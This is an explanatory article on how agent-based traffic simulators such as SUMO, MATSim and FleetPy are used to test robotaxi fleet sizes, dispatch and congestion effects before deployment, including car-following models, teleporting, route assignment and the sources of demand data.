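# City-scale traffic simulation as a test of autonomous taxi services before deployment

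## Autonomous taxi services and the simulators used to test them

An autonomous taxi, or robotaxi, is a driverless car that carries passengers on request as part of a centrally managed fleet. A passenger books through an app, the operator's software picks a car, and the car drives to the pickup point, the destination, and then its next task. Before a service opens or expands in a city, the operator or the city government can simulate it with a computer model that represents every car and passenger individually. The model estimates how many cars the service needs, how long passengers will wait, and how much the extra cars will slow other traffic.

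Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026) and operated in 15 US cities (Hong, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, 2026). In China, Pony AI reported a fleet of 2,768 robotaxis in its third-quarter results (*内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*, 2026). Apollo Go, owned by the Chinese search company Baidu, had reached 30 cities by October, some of them only for tests (杨, *百度Q3财报*, 2026).

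Engineers also use simulation to test the driving software itself, by feeding it artificial camera images or putting it in difficult situations on a virtual road. In a city-scale fleet simulation, the modeller assumes the cars drive competently and studies how many cars the service uses, where it sends them, and how they affect the streets.

### Why operators simulate first

Waymo reportedly wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, and someone has to decide how many each city gets. Testing fleet sizes on the street is expensive because an operator would have to buy and station 1,500 cars to learn that 1,200 were enough. A street trial also has no control, since the operator can't repeat the same day with a different number of cars.

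California's figures for the third quarter of 2026 illustrate the problem. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses data from the state regulator to show that Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles than in the previous quarter while rides fell 3%. The share of miles with no rider aboard rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Hubbard lists three possible causes: the fleet may have outgrown demand, Waymo was preparing to serve new territory, and its cars were only gradually returning to the freeways after a pause of more than two months. Hubbard concludes that the data are not enough to separate their effects.

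Comparing cities doesn't help much either. Bloomberg's estimates, which Herger reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026), put more than 900 Waymo cars on some 310 square kilometres of Los Angeles and more than 500 on some 900 square kilometres of Phoenix. On those round figures, Los Angeles has about five times as many Waymo cars per square kilometre. But the cities also differ in their streets, congestion and alternatives to a taxi, any of which could account for a difference in waiting times.

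Dispatch, the choice of which taxi serves which request, is software and so seems easier to vary, but two rules are hard to compare within one fleet. If an operator applied one rule to half of the requests and a second rule to the rest, both would draw on the same idle cars. A rule that always sent the nearest car would then score well partly because it left the other passengers with distant ones. Effects on congestion are also hard to measure before deployment. A few hundred taxis in a large city probably change congestion by less than it varies from day to day, so an operator could measure the effect only after deploying a larger fleet.

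In a simulation, the modeller can change only the fleet size and keep the streets, the other cars and the list of trips the same. This isolates the effect of fleet size, but the comparison is between two simulated days, and its value depends on how the modeller built them.

### What the models keep track of

An agent-based simulation represents each traveller and vehicle separately and derives city-wide results from their interactions. If traffic slows when 2,000 taxis are added, for example, it slows because individual simulated cars get in each other's way, not because the program contains a preset percentage slowdown.

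Researchers disagree about what makes a traffic simulator agent-based. In *An Overview of Agent-Based Traffic Simulators*, Nguyen, Farrenkopf and colleagues (2021) reserve "fully agent-based" for simulators whose travellers and vehicles pursue their own goals, so they list SUMO, one of the most widely used open-source traffic simulators, as "not agent-based". That definition is reasonable for studying how people decide to travel. A looser one is enough for simulating a taxi fleet, which requires an individual history for each car and passenger, and SUMO provides this.

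Traffic models also differ in how much detail they include about each car. A macroscopic model represents aggregate quantities for each stretch of road, such as vehicles per hour and average speed, rather than individual cars. Such models run fast and suit motorways and large regions. They are of little use for dispatch, because dispatch depends on which taxis are near a passenger.

A queue-based simulation tracks individual vehicles but treats each road as a queue with limited outflow and space. On a 300-metre street where cars travel at 10 metres per second, a car cannot leave for at least 30 seconds after entering. It then waits its turn. If the junction ahead lets one car through every four seconds, a car with nine others in front of it waits more than half a minute longer. When the street is full, cars bound for it must wait on the previous street. The program stores the order of the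 cars and the earliest time each may leave, but not their positions along the street. Queue-based models fall within the wider category that Nguyen and colleagues call mesoscopic, which covers everything between aggregate flow and full detail.

A microscopic simulation updates each vehicle's position and speed at short intervals, typically one second, using rules for how a driver follows the car in front. When a taxi stops in the traffic lane to let someone out, the simulated cars behind it brake, then change lanes or wait. A queue-based model does not represent positions along a street, so the modeller must add the obstruction by hand, for example as a temporary cut in the street's outflow, or leave it out. Leaving it out is a significant omission because taxis routinely stop to pick up and drop off passengers.

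A more detailed traffic model needs more computing time and more data. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a macroscopic model may need little more than the capacity and travel time of the main routes, whereas a microscopic one needs data on lanes, junction types and traffic signals, and that an error in any of these can change the result considerably.

### One request from booking to idle time

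A single request passes through much the same stages in any fleet simulator. FleetPy, a program for on-demand fleets from the Technical University of Munich, sets them out in unusual detail. In the Manhattan example in *FleetPy* (Engelhardt, Dandl and colleagues, 2022), the operator collects requests for 60 seconds before assigning cars, rules out waits of more than six minutes, and allows 30 seconds for getting in or out. The timeline below uses those settings with invented times and distances.

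| Time | Event | Distance | What determines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00:20 | A passenger requests a ride | | Demand |
| 8:01:00 | The operator assigns a taxi and offers a pickup time; the passenger accepts | | Fleet control, then demand |
| 8:01:00 to 8:04:20 | The taxi drives to the pickup point | 1 km, empty | Traffic |
| 8:04:20 to 8:04:50 | The passenger gets in | | A fixed setting |
| 8:04:50 to 8:16:50 | The taxi carries the passenger | 4 km, occupied | Traffic |
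| 8:16:50 to 8:17:20 | The passenger gets out | | A fixed setting |
| 8:17:20 to 8:22:00 | The taxi waits at the kerb | | Fleet control |
| 8:22:00 to 8:25:00 | The taxi drives to a busier district | 1 km, empty | Fleet control, then traffic |

Three parts of the model produce this sequence. The demand part supplies the passengers, each with a time, an origin and a destination, and determines whether they accept the operator's offer. The traffic part determines how long each drive takes. The fleet control part represents the operator's software, which handles dispatch and, where the service allows it, pooling (carrying passengers with separate bookings in one vehicle at the same time). It also manages the idle minutes at the end of the table through staging (waiting at the kerb between a drop-off and the next pickup) and repositioning (sending an idle taxi to where the operator expects requests).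 In an electric fleet, it also schedules charging.

The parts affect one another, so the result can't be worked out with simple arithmetic. A jam on the way to a pickup keeps the taxi busy for longer, so the next passenger is offered a more distant car with a longer quoted wait and may decline it, which leaves that car free for someone else. FleetPy also keeps the operator's plan separate from what the vehicle actually does. The plan may have the taxi arriving at 8:04:20 when it actually arrives at 8:06, so a modeller can study an operator that misjudges traffic, as real operators do.

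In the Manhattan example, the operator makes no offer if no car can reach the passenger within six minutes, and the passenger leaves unserved.

### The usual measures

Waiting time runs from the request to the taxi's arrival, which is four minutes in the timeline above. The share of requests served is the fraction that end in a ride. Comparing two fleets requires both numbers, because an operator can shorten the average wait by turning away passengers who are hard to reach. In the Manhattan example, no passenger who gets a ride waits longer than the six-minute limit, however small the fleet, so a shortage of cars mainly lowers the share of requests served.

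A count of "unserved" passengers can also combine those who got no offer with those who declined one. Engelhardt and colleagues first simulated passengers who accepted every offer, then passengers who always accepted a wait of up to four minutes but grew steadily less willing between four and six. The fleet served fewer passengers in the second case, but fewer went without an offer because each refusal left a car available for someone else. A planner who saw only the lower share served might order more cars, even though part of the shortfall came from passengers who declined an offer because of the wait.

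The empty distance share, also known as deadheading, is the fraction of a fleet's total distance driven with no passenger on board. The taxi in the timeline drove two of its six kilometres empty, so its share is one third. As long as passengers don't pool, the share translates directly into driving per ride:

distance driven per kilometre of passenger travel = 1 / (1 − empty distance share)

Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars in California drove 47.9% of their miles without a rider. That means they drove about 1.9 miles in total for every mile with a rider aboard, up from 1.7 a quarter earlier.

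Total vehicle distance is the sum of the kilometres driven by all vehicles, occupied or empty. Whether a taxi service raises it depends on how its passengers would otherwise have travelled. A taxi trip that replaces a private car trip adds roughly the taxi's empty kilometres, while one that replaces a bus ride adds the whole trip, because the bus runs anyway. Modellers call the decision between taxi, private car, public transport, cycling and walking "mode choice".

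The remaining measure is the delay that taxis cause to background traffic, meaning all simulated vehicles outside the taxi fleet. It is the extra time these vehicles need for their trips compared with a run without taxis. A simulator can measure this delay only if its taxis take up room on the road and slow the cars around them. Several fleet simulators don't meet that condition in their usual form.

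### SUMO, MATSim and FleetPy

The German Aerospace Center developed SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility) and released it as open-source software in 2001. SUMO has been a project of the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source software, since 2017, and its developers still release regular versions, most recently 1.28.0 in October 2026. It is a microscopic simulator and is strongest at modelling street-level detail, such as lanes, signals, and the braking and queueing behind a stopped car. It models people much more simply. The modeller typically supplies a fixed list of trips, so a simulated traveller whose taxi comes late one day does not switch to the bus the next.

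Researchers can connect their own fleet software to SUMO through TraCI, an interface that lets an outside program read and control a running simulation. Engelhardt and colleagues describe a similar, earlier setup in which SUMO moved the vehicles and JADE, a platform for software agents, managed the fleet. Their comparison of simulators lists no ready-made modules for repositioning, pricing or charging in that setup.

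MATSim, begun in 2004 at ETH Zurich, simulates people's days in detail. Each simulated person has several alternative plans, such as home, work, shop and home again, with times, routes and means of transport. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the program runs one plan per person, scores how well the day went, lets some people revise their plans, and then runs the same day again. Plans with higher scores are more likely to be chosen. The cycle repeats until scores settle. Demand for taxis can therefore be an output of the simulation, which is important for cities concerned about losing bus passengers to taxis.

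In exchange, MATSim models streets more simply, moving vehicles through queues. It also simplifies booking. In the classification by Engelhardt and colleagues, MATSim passengers book without first seeing an offer they could turn down. A long wait lowers the score of that day's plan and makes a different choice more likely in the next round, so passengers adjust between rounds rather than while booking.

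FleetPy models the taxi service in more detail than the traffic. Offers, refusals, pooling, repositioning, charging and fares each have their own module, which a researcher can replace separately. Traffic is mostly an input. The program reads each street's travel time from a file, and these times may change over the day but do not respond to the taxis, so adding a thousand cars to the fleet does not slow any vehicle. This simplification is reasonable for comparing two dispatch rules in a small fleet, but researchers cannot estimate delay to other traffic unless they connect a traffic model that responds to the taxis.

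Even when traffic is only an input to the simulation, the way it is modelled affects the results. Engelhardt and colleagues simulated their Manhattan fleet of 380 cars, serving a tenth of the taxi trips recorded over three days in June 2016, on different versions of the same street network. In one version, speeds on every street changed by a common factor through the day. In another, each street had its own travel times, but the average speed across the network was the same. During part of the day, the fleet left fewer passengers unserved in the second version because cars could take the streets that happened to be fast. A simulation with the correct average speed for the city can therefore still give the wrong number of unserved passengers.

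POLARIS, from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and SimMobility both combine detailed models of people's daily activities with mesoscopic traffic simulation. MaaSSim focuses on interactions between a platform, its drivers and its passengers, and keeps travel times constant. Researchers also combine programs. For example, FleetPy's developers have linked it to mobiTopp, which models how people choose to travel, to study pooled rides with more realistic passengers than FleetPy simulates alone.

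## How simulated vehicles move through the road network

To show how much taxis slow other traffic, a simulator has to calculate travel times from the movements of the cars. SUMO does this on a map that specifies every lane and every permitted turn.

### From a map to a road network

In SUMO, an edge is a stretch of street that carries traffic in one direction, so a two-way street consists of two edges. Each edge contains one or more lanes, and each lane has a shape, a length and a speed limit. Edges meet at junctions, where the network file lists the lanes a car may enter from each incoming lane. For each of these connections, a right-of-way table shows which other connections conflict with it and which of those have priority. For traffic lights, the file contains a signal program that gives the duration of each phase and the colour for every connection.

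SUMO's converter, netconvert, can build such a network from OpenStreetMap, a free world map edited by volunteers. OpenStreetMap often lacks details that a microscopic simulation needs, so netconvert fills them in using rules of thumb. SUMO's *OpenStreetMap* guide describes the resulting errors.

Streets with a grass strip or tram line down the middle often cause problems in the simulated network. OpenStreetMap represents such a street as two parallel lines, so a cross street meets it at two junctions a few metres apart. The short edge between them has room for very few cars, and SUMO's developers warn that this can cause jams and even deadlocks. If each junction also gets its own unsynchronised traffic light, traffic there collapses. An option in SUMO's netconvert tool merges such junctions automatically, but it misses some complicated ones and occasionally merges junctions that should stay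 separate.

OpenStreetMap mappers often place a traffic signal ahead of the junction, and netconvert may then leave the junction without one. By default, the connections between lanes are guesses. The converter fills in missing speed limits with values for each road type, which the developers chose ad hoc and have not verified. Acceleration lanes are often missing from motorway ramps. Jakob Erdmann, a SUMO developer, wrote on the project's mailing list in 2020 that OpenStreetMap lane counts are commonly incomplete and can be a major source of simulated jams.

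Errors in the road map may not cancel out when a modeller compares two fleets on the same network. If the map shows one lane on a street that has two, adding 500 taxis will delay traffic there more in the simulation than in the real city.

Correcting a large road network takes a lot of work. *GTA* (2026), which uses language models to simulate travellers' choices, modelled how a sample of Berlin's population would travel. It simulated traffic in SUMO only for Wedding, a district of about 87,000 residents, because the network for the whole city needed too many manual corrections.

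*Simulating platooned connected autonomous vehicle in a large scale urban scenario* (Schweizer, Poliziani and Rupi, 2022) uses a corrected model of Bologna's road network, with 32,409 road links and 14,724 junctions, 530 of which have traffic lights. The model's builders found broken connections by matching recorded GPS tracks to the imported map. They generated the signals by rule of thumb, then edited the large signal systems in and around the centre using the city's plans.

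### Following the car in front

At every time step, SUMO gives each car a new speed. Its default method is a modified version of a model that Stefan Krauss developed in the 1990s. A car drives as fast as it can while still being able to stop if the car in front brakes. The textbook form of the rule is:

v_safe = v_l + (g − v_l·τ) / ((v + v_l)/(2b) + τ)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
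| v_safe | Highest safe speed for the following car in the next step | To be calculated |
| v_l | Speed of the car in front (the leader) | 10 m/s |
| v | Current speed of the following car | 12 m/s |
| g | Gap between the cars, minus the space drivers keep when stationary | 15 m |
| τ (tau) | Time gap the driver tries to keep | 1 s |
| b | Normal maximum braking | 4.5 m/s² |

At the leader's speed, the follower would need a gap of 10 × 1 = 10 metres. It has 15 metres, which is 5 more than it needs. The denominator is 22/9 + 1, or about 3.44 seconds. Dividing 5 by 3.44 gives 1.45, so the safe speed is 1.45 m/s above the leader's, or about 11.5 m/s, and the follower slows down slightly. With a gap of exactly 10 metres, the safe speed would equal the leader's, and with a smaller gap it would be lower.

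SUMO no longer uses this exact formula. Erdmann and Wagner (2025), in *SUMO's Interpretation of the Krauß Model*, explain that it is an approximation that avoids a square root, which was slow to compute in the late 1990s, and that it may have appeared only in very early versions of the program. The condition behind it is:

v²/(2b) + v·τ ≤ v_l²/(2b) + g

The left side is the distance the follower covers while reacting and braking to a stop. The right side is the leader's braking distance plus the gap. Solving this exactly for the two cars above also gives about 11.5 m/s. Simulated cars change speed in jumps, once per step, and Erdmann and Wagner report that the exact solution could then cause collisions. SUMO therefore adds up braking distances step by step, which gives about 11.7 m/s for the same cars. The textbook formula is close enough to show what SUMO does when the aim is to estimate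 a taxi's journey time.

SUMO takes the lowest of the safe speed, the speed the car can reach by accelerating for one step, and the speed its driver would choose on an empty road. It then subtracts a random amount to represent imperfect driving. A parameter called sigma sets the maximum size of this reduction. At the default sigma of 0.5, a car that can accelerate at 2.6 m/s² loses between zero and 1.3 m/s in a one-second step. Using the textbook formula, the follower in the example would end up at about 10.2 to 11.5 m/s and would move forward by that many metres during the step.

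In dense traffic, one car's random slowdown makes the next car brake, and the disturbance can travel backwards through the queue. Drivers also differ in their preferred speed. According to SUMO's *Definition of Vehicles, Vehicle Types, and Routes*, about 95% of cars aim for 80% to 120% of the speed limit by default.

### Lanes and junctions

Updating vehicle speeds takes only about a third of SUMO's computing time, according to Erdmann and Wagner. Lane changes and junctions take the rest, and they also account for much of the delay in city traffic.

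*Lane-Changing Model in SUMO* (Erdmann, 2014) gives simulated drivers four reasons to change lanes. In order of priority, they change to stay on their route, to make room for another car, to get past a slow one, and to clear the overtaking lane. A route-related change becomes urgent when the distance left in the lane falls below the car's expected speed × the number of lanes to cross × a time allowance, which is 10 seconds for a move to the left and 20 for a move to the right. For a car travelling at 14 m/s on an otherwise empty road, a move two lanes to the left becomes urgent 280 metres before the end of its lane. When a change is urgent, the driver adjusts speed to fit into a gap, and cars in the way may slow down to open one.

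Some of the model's numbers have little basis in measured driving. For instance, cars that must cross several lanes keep 20 or 40 metres free at the end of the lane so that they don't block each other. Erdmann chose these distances because they prevented deadlocks and wrote that they should eventually undergo "rigorous calibration".

A car without priority approaches a junction ready to brake, and stops only if traffic with priority is in the way. SUMO's *Intersections* describes other rules. A car turning left may wait inside the junction for a gap in oncoming traffic. Cars slow down in bends, to about 27 km/h for a turn with a 10-metre radius. They also stay out of a junction if they would probably get stuck in it.

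At first, a simulated driver on a side road enters the main road only if nobody has to slow down. The driver's "impatience" grows with the waiting time, and after three minutes at the default setting, the driver takes any gap that avoids a collision, even if another car has to brake as hard as it can. Without a rule like this, a side road could stay blocked for as long as the main road was busy.

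### How drivers choose routes

A car also needs a route. Suppose 1,000 commuters can choose between a main road that takes 10 minutes when empty and a detour that takes 14. If each picks the faster road, ignoring other traffic, all 1,000 take the main road and jam it. If they all then switch, they jam the detour instead.

SUMO's tool for this problem, duaIterate, simulates the same period of traffic repeatedly. After each run, it recalculates the travel time on every street and searches for better routes. According to SUMO's *Dynamic User Assignment*, the tool avoids mass switching by keeping up to five alternative routes for each driver and picking one at random, with probabilities that depend on their travel times. Under the default method, it also gradually updates a driver's estimate for a route not taken in the latest run, adding 30% of the latest figure to 70% of the old estimate. If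 a driver remembers a route as taking 20 minutes and the latest run suggests 10, the new estimate is 17.

The aim is a user equilibrium, a state in which no driver could save time by changing route. By default, duaIterate stops after 50 rounds, even if it has not reached equilibrium. More rounds make equilibrium more likely but do not guarantee it, according to SUMO's *Assign*, and the developers warn that results may still vary after 1,000 rounds. A modeller can force the routes to settle by letting fewer and fewer drivers change them. Stable travel times are then little evidence that drivers have found good routes, because most drivers could no longer switch.

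Some published studies stop after far fewer rounds. *Semi-Autonomous Electric Vehicles in Platooning Mode and Their Effects on Travel Time* (2022), which simulated delivery vans in Upper Austria, used three. The number of rounds matters for a taxi study because the fleet's effect may be small. If average travel time still shifts by 2% from one round to the next, a 1% difference between runs with and without taxis could come entirely from routes that are still changing.

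This procedure suits taxis poorly because nobody knows their trips until the dispatch software assigns them. A simpler method is to give each car the fastest route under current conditions when it sets off. The modeller can also have the car check for a faster route along the way. SUMO's developers report that this method works well in practice for larger simulations.

In MATSim, routes are part of the daily plans that simulated people revise between runs. Nguyen and colleagues call this process co-evolutionary, meaning that everyone improves their own plans at the same time and the program does not search for the plan that would be best for the whole city.

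### Teleporting and hidden gridlock

Simulated traffic can lock up completely. For example, if four one-way streets around a city block are all full and the first car on each is waiting to enter the next, none of those cars can move until another does. Real drivers might reverse, squeeze past or turn into a driveway, but cars in SUMO can't.

SUMO clears blocked queues by "teleporting" cars. If the first car in a queue has stood still at a junction for more than 300 seconds, the program takes it off the road and puts it on the next street of its route if there is space. Otherwise, the car stays outside the network, invisible to other traffic, and moves along its route at the average speed of each street until there is room for it to return. If it reaches the end of its route first, the program removes it from the simulation.

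SUMO would remove the first car on each street around the city block after five minutes, and the cars behind would move up. The jam would then shrink by about one car per street every five minutes, but only because SUMO was removing cars. The average trip time would look bad but not catastrophic, and a planner who saw only the average might not realise that the district was gridlocked.

Teleporting can bias a taxi experiment in the fleet's favour. If adding taxis causes more gridlock in a district, SUMO also removes more cars from the streets there, so the simulated delay understates the harm. Taxis can also trigger teleports directly, because when a taxi stops in a traffic lane for longer than the limit, SUMO may teleport the car stuck behind it and log the reason as "blocked". The choice of output matters too, because SUMO's street-by-street averages count teleports, but its record of vehicle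 positions omits cars while they are off the road.

SUMO's developers have offered rules of thumb for how many teleports are acceptable. In the mailing-list thread *Are the data contains "Teleporting Vehicle" Trust-able?*, Erdmann wrote that his team did not worry about teleports in a simulation of Berlin if they affected fewer than 1 in 250 vehicles (0.4%). In *Teleporting Vehicle* (2021), a developer gave a stricter limit of 0.1% of traffic for large simulations, but knew of no studies on acceptable levels. Even 0.1% could be too many if the teleports cluster. That limit allows 500 teleports in a run with 500,000 trips, and if they all happened downtown during the evening rush, they could distort the waiting times of a fleet that works mainly there.

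Erdmann recommends checking a sample of teleports to see whether they come from plausible jams or from errors in the network, signals or demand. Changing the 300-second limit is another useful check, because a result that barely changes depends little on teleporting. Erdmann also pointed out in *Simulation locked* (2020) that the timing of teleports indicates when a jam began.

A modeller can also switch teleporting off. *On Urban Traffic Flow Benefits of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) did so, but discarded any car that could not enter the network at its planned time, which also relieves congestion. *Experiences with a simplified microsimulation for the Dallas/Fort Worth area* (1997) ended the run once the number of vehicles on the road had stayed constant for more than 600 steps. Ending the run gives no figures for the rest of the day, but it prevents gridlock from being mistaken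 for slow traffic.

### MATSim's queues

MATSim avoids most of this detail by treating each street as a queue. Suppose 40 cars enter a 300-metre street together. The drive takes 30 seconds when the street is empty, and one car can leave every 2 seconds. The first car leaves after 30 seconds and the last after 30 + 39 × 2 = 108 seconds. The average travel time is 69 seconds, so the queue delays each car by an average of 39 seconds.

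A microscopic model with one-second steps would need about 2,760 speed updates for these cars (40 cars × 69 seconds), plus checks for lane changes and priority. The queue model processes each car only when it enters and when it leaves, for a total of 80 events. This reduction in computation makes it practical to simulate a whole region's day repeatedly while people revise their plans.

The queue model calculates the 108 seconds from the outflow limit, which the modeller must supply. In SUMO, the outflow results from how quickly drivers pull away, how long the light stays green and whether a car waiting to turn left blocks the lane. In the basic queue model, cars leave in the order they entered, so they cannot overtake.

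Basic queue models also free up space on a full street too soon. At 7.5 metres per car, 40 cars fill a single lane of 300 metres. When the first one leaves, the model immediately has room for another at the far end. On a real street, every car in the line has to move up first, which takes around 40 seconds if each driver starts about a second after the one in front. Some queue models include this delay, but in the others jams clear too easily.

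SUMO also has a queue-based mode, which its developers call mesoscopic, so a modeller can run the same network at either level of detail and compare the results.

### Simulating an autonomous car

In most traffic simulations, an autonomous car is an ordinary simulated car with different settings. The modeller might set sigma to zero to remove random slowdowns, keep the car close to the speed limit, or switch off its impatience at junctions. SUMO also has car-following models for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance using the car's own sensors, and for a cooperative version in which cars exchange data by radio.

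The most influential setting is often τ, the time gap to the car in front. In a steady stream at 10 m/s with τ at 1 second, each car takes up 17.5 metres: a 10-metre gap, 2.5 metres of standing distance and 5 metres of car. A lane then carries about 2,060 cars an hour. With τ at 0.5 seconds it carries 2,880, and with τ at 2 seconds about 1,310. A modeller who assumes short gaps has therefore assumed much of the benefit that appears in the results. A modeller could also assume longer gaps, since Schweizer and colleagues cite the argument that autonomous cars driving individually leave larger gaps than people do and so reduce capacity.

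A simulated driver in SUMO can react only once per time step, and SUMO's *Car-Following-Models* warns that a time gap (τ) shorter than the reaction time leads to unsafe driving and sometimes collisions. Simulating half-second gaps therefore requires steps of half a second or less, which means at least twice as many updates as with one-second steps.

Schweizer and colleagues tested an optimistic version of autonomous driving by simulating one morning rush hour in Bologna, once with ordinary cars and once with connected autonomous cars in place of every private car. The autonomous cars formed platoons, in which several vehicles follow a leader at short distances. An external module controlled the platoons through TraCI. Cars that drove alone or led a platoon had a reaction time of 0.8 seconds and, when stationary, kept at least 1 metre from the car in front. Followers had a reaction time of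 0.2 seconds and, when stationary, kept at least 0.3 metres. A car trying to catch up with a platoon could drive at up to twice the normal speed.

The first attempts at platooning caused deadlocks at roundabouts and closely spaced junctions. The deadlocks stopped when a car could join a platoon only if it shared at least 500 metres and three edges of its route with the leader.

| Result | Trips within the core: ordinary cars | Trips within the core: autonomous cars | Trips from, to or through outside areas: ordinary cars | Trips from, to or through outside areas: autonomous cars |
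|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed (km/h) | 26.2 | 28.2 | 45.0 | 54.3 |
| Average trip duration (seconds) | 646 | 607 | 970 | 904 |
| Trips completed in the hour | 12,061 | 12,288 | 44,941 | 47,590 |

Average speed rose by 7.6% for trips within the dense core and by 20.6% for trips that also used the less dense periphery. (The paper's conclusion gives these gains as about 2% and 6%, but those figures match the increase in completed trips.) Trip durations fell by only 6% to 7% in both groups, though a 20.6% higher speed would normally cut them by about 17%. One reason may be that faster traffic let more long trips finish within the hour, which would raise the average duration.

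Schweizer and colleagues attribute the higher speeds mainly to cars that were allowed to speed while catching up, and write that without extreme speeding the advantage of platoons would hardly be measurable. Fuel use rose by 4.7%. They conclude that connected autonomous cars alone are unlikely to reduce congestion in a city. Because the assumptions were so favourable, the result is fairly strong evidence against large gains from platoons on city streets, at least in a network like Bologna's. It is weaker evidence about taxis, because the simulated cars replaced private cars one for one and never drove empty. The researchers leave shared vehicles, which would add empty driving, to future work.

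The capacity gain from connected cars also depends on the type of road. The paper cites an earlier simulation of a single motorway lane without junctions in which connected cars raised capacity by 80%, while a simulation of an urban network found a gain of about 16%. A capacity figure from a motorway is therefore a poor input for a model of downtown taxis.

### Computing time

SUMO can simulate a day of traffic in a large city within minutes if the modeller simplifies how cars move. *Calibration of Vehicular Traffic Simulation Models by Local Optimization* (2025) simulated 24 hours of Brussels traffic in at most 11 minutes. Its cars still waited at lights and gave way, but they jumped across each junction instead of driving through it, except where the street ahead was more than 40% full.

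Larger networks can take far longer to simulate, even in the faster queue-based mode. *BO4Mob* (2025), a set of test problems for estimating travel demand, reports SUMO running times from under one second for a single motorway ramp to more than 11 hours for its largest region.

Route choice multiplies these times. Fifty rounds at 11 minutes take about nine hours, and fifty at 40,000 seconds take 23 days. The modeller then has to repeat the simulation for each fleet size and dispatch rule. Many modellers save time by simulating only a sample of the population, and others use coarser time steps. *Data-driven regional traffic simulation from heterogeneous mobility sources* (2026) simulated a Monday with 1.99 million travellers in 7.1 minutes on a four-core desktop computer by updating them every 10 seconds. A car at 10 m/s covers 100 metres between updates, so such a model can't show cars braking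 behind a stopped taxi.

One way to keep the detail is to run the simulation on graphics processors (GPUs). They perform thousands of similar calculations at once, which suits a model that applies the same rules to every car. *MOSS* (2024) splits each time step into two stages so that the program never reads and changes a car's data at the same time. *Large Scale Multi-GPU Based Parallel Traffic Simulation for Accelerated Traffic Assignment* (2024) reports that an earlier regional simulation handled 3.2 million trips on a single GPU. The paper's own program, LPSim, spreads the work over several GPUs.

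*A GPU-accelerated Large-scale Simulator for Transportation System Optimization Benchmarking* (2024) compared how many vehicles different microscopic simulators could handle at ten updates per second. SUMO handled fewer than 10,000, two other open simulators about 130,000 and 150,000, and the new GPU program more than 10 million. SUMO normally updates vehicles once per second, so the test required ten times as many updates as a typical city run. Even so, the speedup is large enough to make full-size microscopic simulations of the biggest cities feasible. In a taxi study, the simulator must also handle pickups and drop-offs and exchange data with the dispatch software throughout the run. The comparison did not measure how long these tasks take.

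## Where simulated passengers and background traffic come from

A traffic simulator needs two lists of trips from the modeller: the ride requests that the taxis will serve, and the trips of everyone else on the road. The requests may come from random draws, records of past taxi rides, tables of movements between districts, or an artificial population with daily schedules. These sources differ most in how they represent people who don't use taxis today. They make most of the trips in almost any city, and a cheap driverless service would have to attract many of them in order to grow.

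### Random trips and the Mannheim example

The simplest method sends each simulated traveller between two random points on the map, as SUMO's randomTrips script does. These travellers can't choose a car or bus instead, so the method doesn't show who would switch to a taxi. The modeller sets the number of requests.

Some studies randomise only part of the trip. Balać, Hörl and Axhausen (2020), in *Fleet sizing for pooled automated vehicle fleets*, describe an early study of Austin, Texas, that took the number of trips from real data but assigned destinations at random. The Austin study found that a driverless fleet could serve the city's private car trips with 90% fewer vehicles. That figure depends partly on the random destinations because they determine trip length, and a taxi on a 10-kilometre trip is busy about twice as long as one on a 5-kilometre trip.

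SUMO4AV, an add-on for SUMO, uses the map to make random trips more plausible. Reichsöllner, Freymann and colleagues (*SUMO4AV*, 2022) tried it on an evening in central Mannheim, Germany, when people leave homes and offices for restaurants, cinemas and gyms.

OSMWebWizard, a SUMO tool, first imported the area from OpenStreetMap. SUMO can display the imported restaurants and offices as coloured shapes, but cars cannot drive to them, because a route in SUMO is a sequence of edges. The SUMO4AV add-on therefore links each place to an edge and stores its position along that edge. For example, a restaurant might become the point 42 metres along a 120-metre edge. The add-on also converts mapped car parks into parking areas for idle taxis, using a default number of spaces if the map doesn't give one.

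In the next step, the Scenario Builder, the user chooses types of place and a number of requests, such as 50 rides from offices to restaurants. For each request, the program picks an office, a restaurant and a time at random. It can also add a ride home after a stay of variable length. The choice isn't weighted by size, so a café with 20 seats is as likely a destination as a restaurant with 300. The program also can't pick a restaurant that is missing from OpenStreetMap. SUMO4AV stores opening times but doesn't use them yet, so it may send people to places that are closed.

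Reichsöllner and colleagues generated 300 requests, all within half an hour, and ran the simulation 14 times with different fleets and dispatch strategies. Passengers waited an average of more than three hours with 10 taxis and more than one hour with 25. The researchers concluded that at least 50 taxis were needed to keep the wait below 30 minutes.

A short calculation gives almost the same waits. The longest run, presumably with 10 taxis, took 26,363 simulated seconds, or 7.3 hours. Each taxi would then have completed 30 rides at about 15 minutes per ride, including the drive to the pickup point. At that rate, 50 taxis need about 88 minutes for all 300 rides. On average, passengers request a taxi 15 minutes into the run and get one at about 44 minutes, a wait of 29 minutes. The same calculation gives 73 minutes for 25 taxis and 3.4 hours for 10. The waits therefore result mostly from putting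 300 requests into half an hour. If the same requests had arrived over three hours, 25 taxis could roughly have kept up.

The simulation also had no background traffic. The city had supplied data from 89 traffic counters, but the simulation became unstable when the researchers added this traffic. They acknowledge that leaving it out may make the results look better than they should.

The Mannheim runs show that the software works at every step from importing the map to calculating waiting times, and that a planner could set up the same kind of test for another city. But the model doesn't reflect how many Mannheim residents go out in the evening or how they travel, so the runs don't show that the city needs 50 taxis.

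### Recorded rides

New York and Chicago publish records of taxi trips, which give modellers real places and times. For their Manhattan example, Engelhardt and colleagues moved each recorded pickup and drop-off to the nearest point in the street network and used the start of the ride as the time of the request. This shortcut is common, but a passenger who looked for a taxi for ten minutes appears in the data ten minutes late, and one who gave up doesn't appear at all. Recorded rides therefore understate demand most where taxis were scarce.

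Location data can also be coarse. *Leveraging Eclipse MOSAIC for Modeling and Analyzing Ride-Hailing Services* (2024) notes that the widely used New York data record zones rather than exact positions. Its simulation of Berlin uses exact pickup and drop-off points from a medium-sized ride-hailing operator.

A modeller who uses only recorded taxi rides assumes that people who don't take taxis today never will. That assumption is acceptable for comparing two dispatch rules, or for simulating a small driverless fleet that takes over existing customers at existing fares, but not for forecasting demand for a service that costs half as much.

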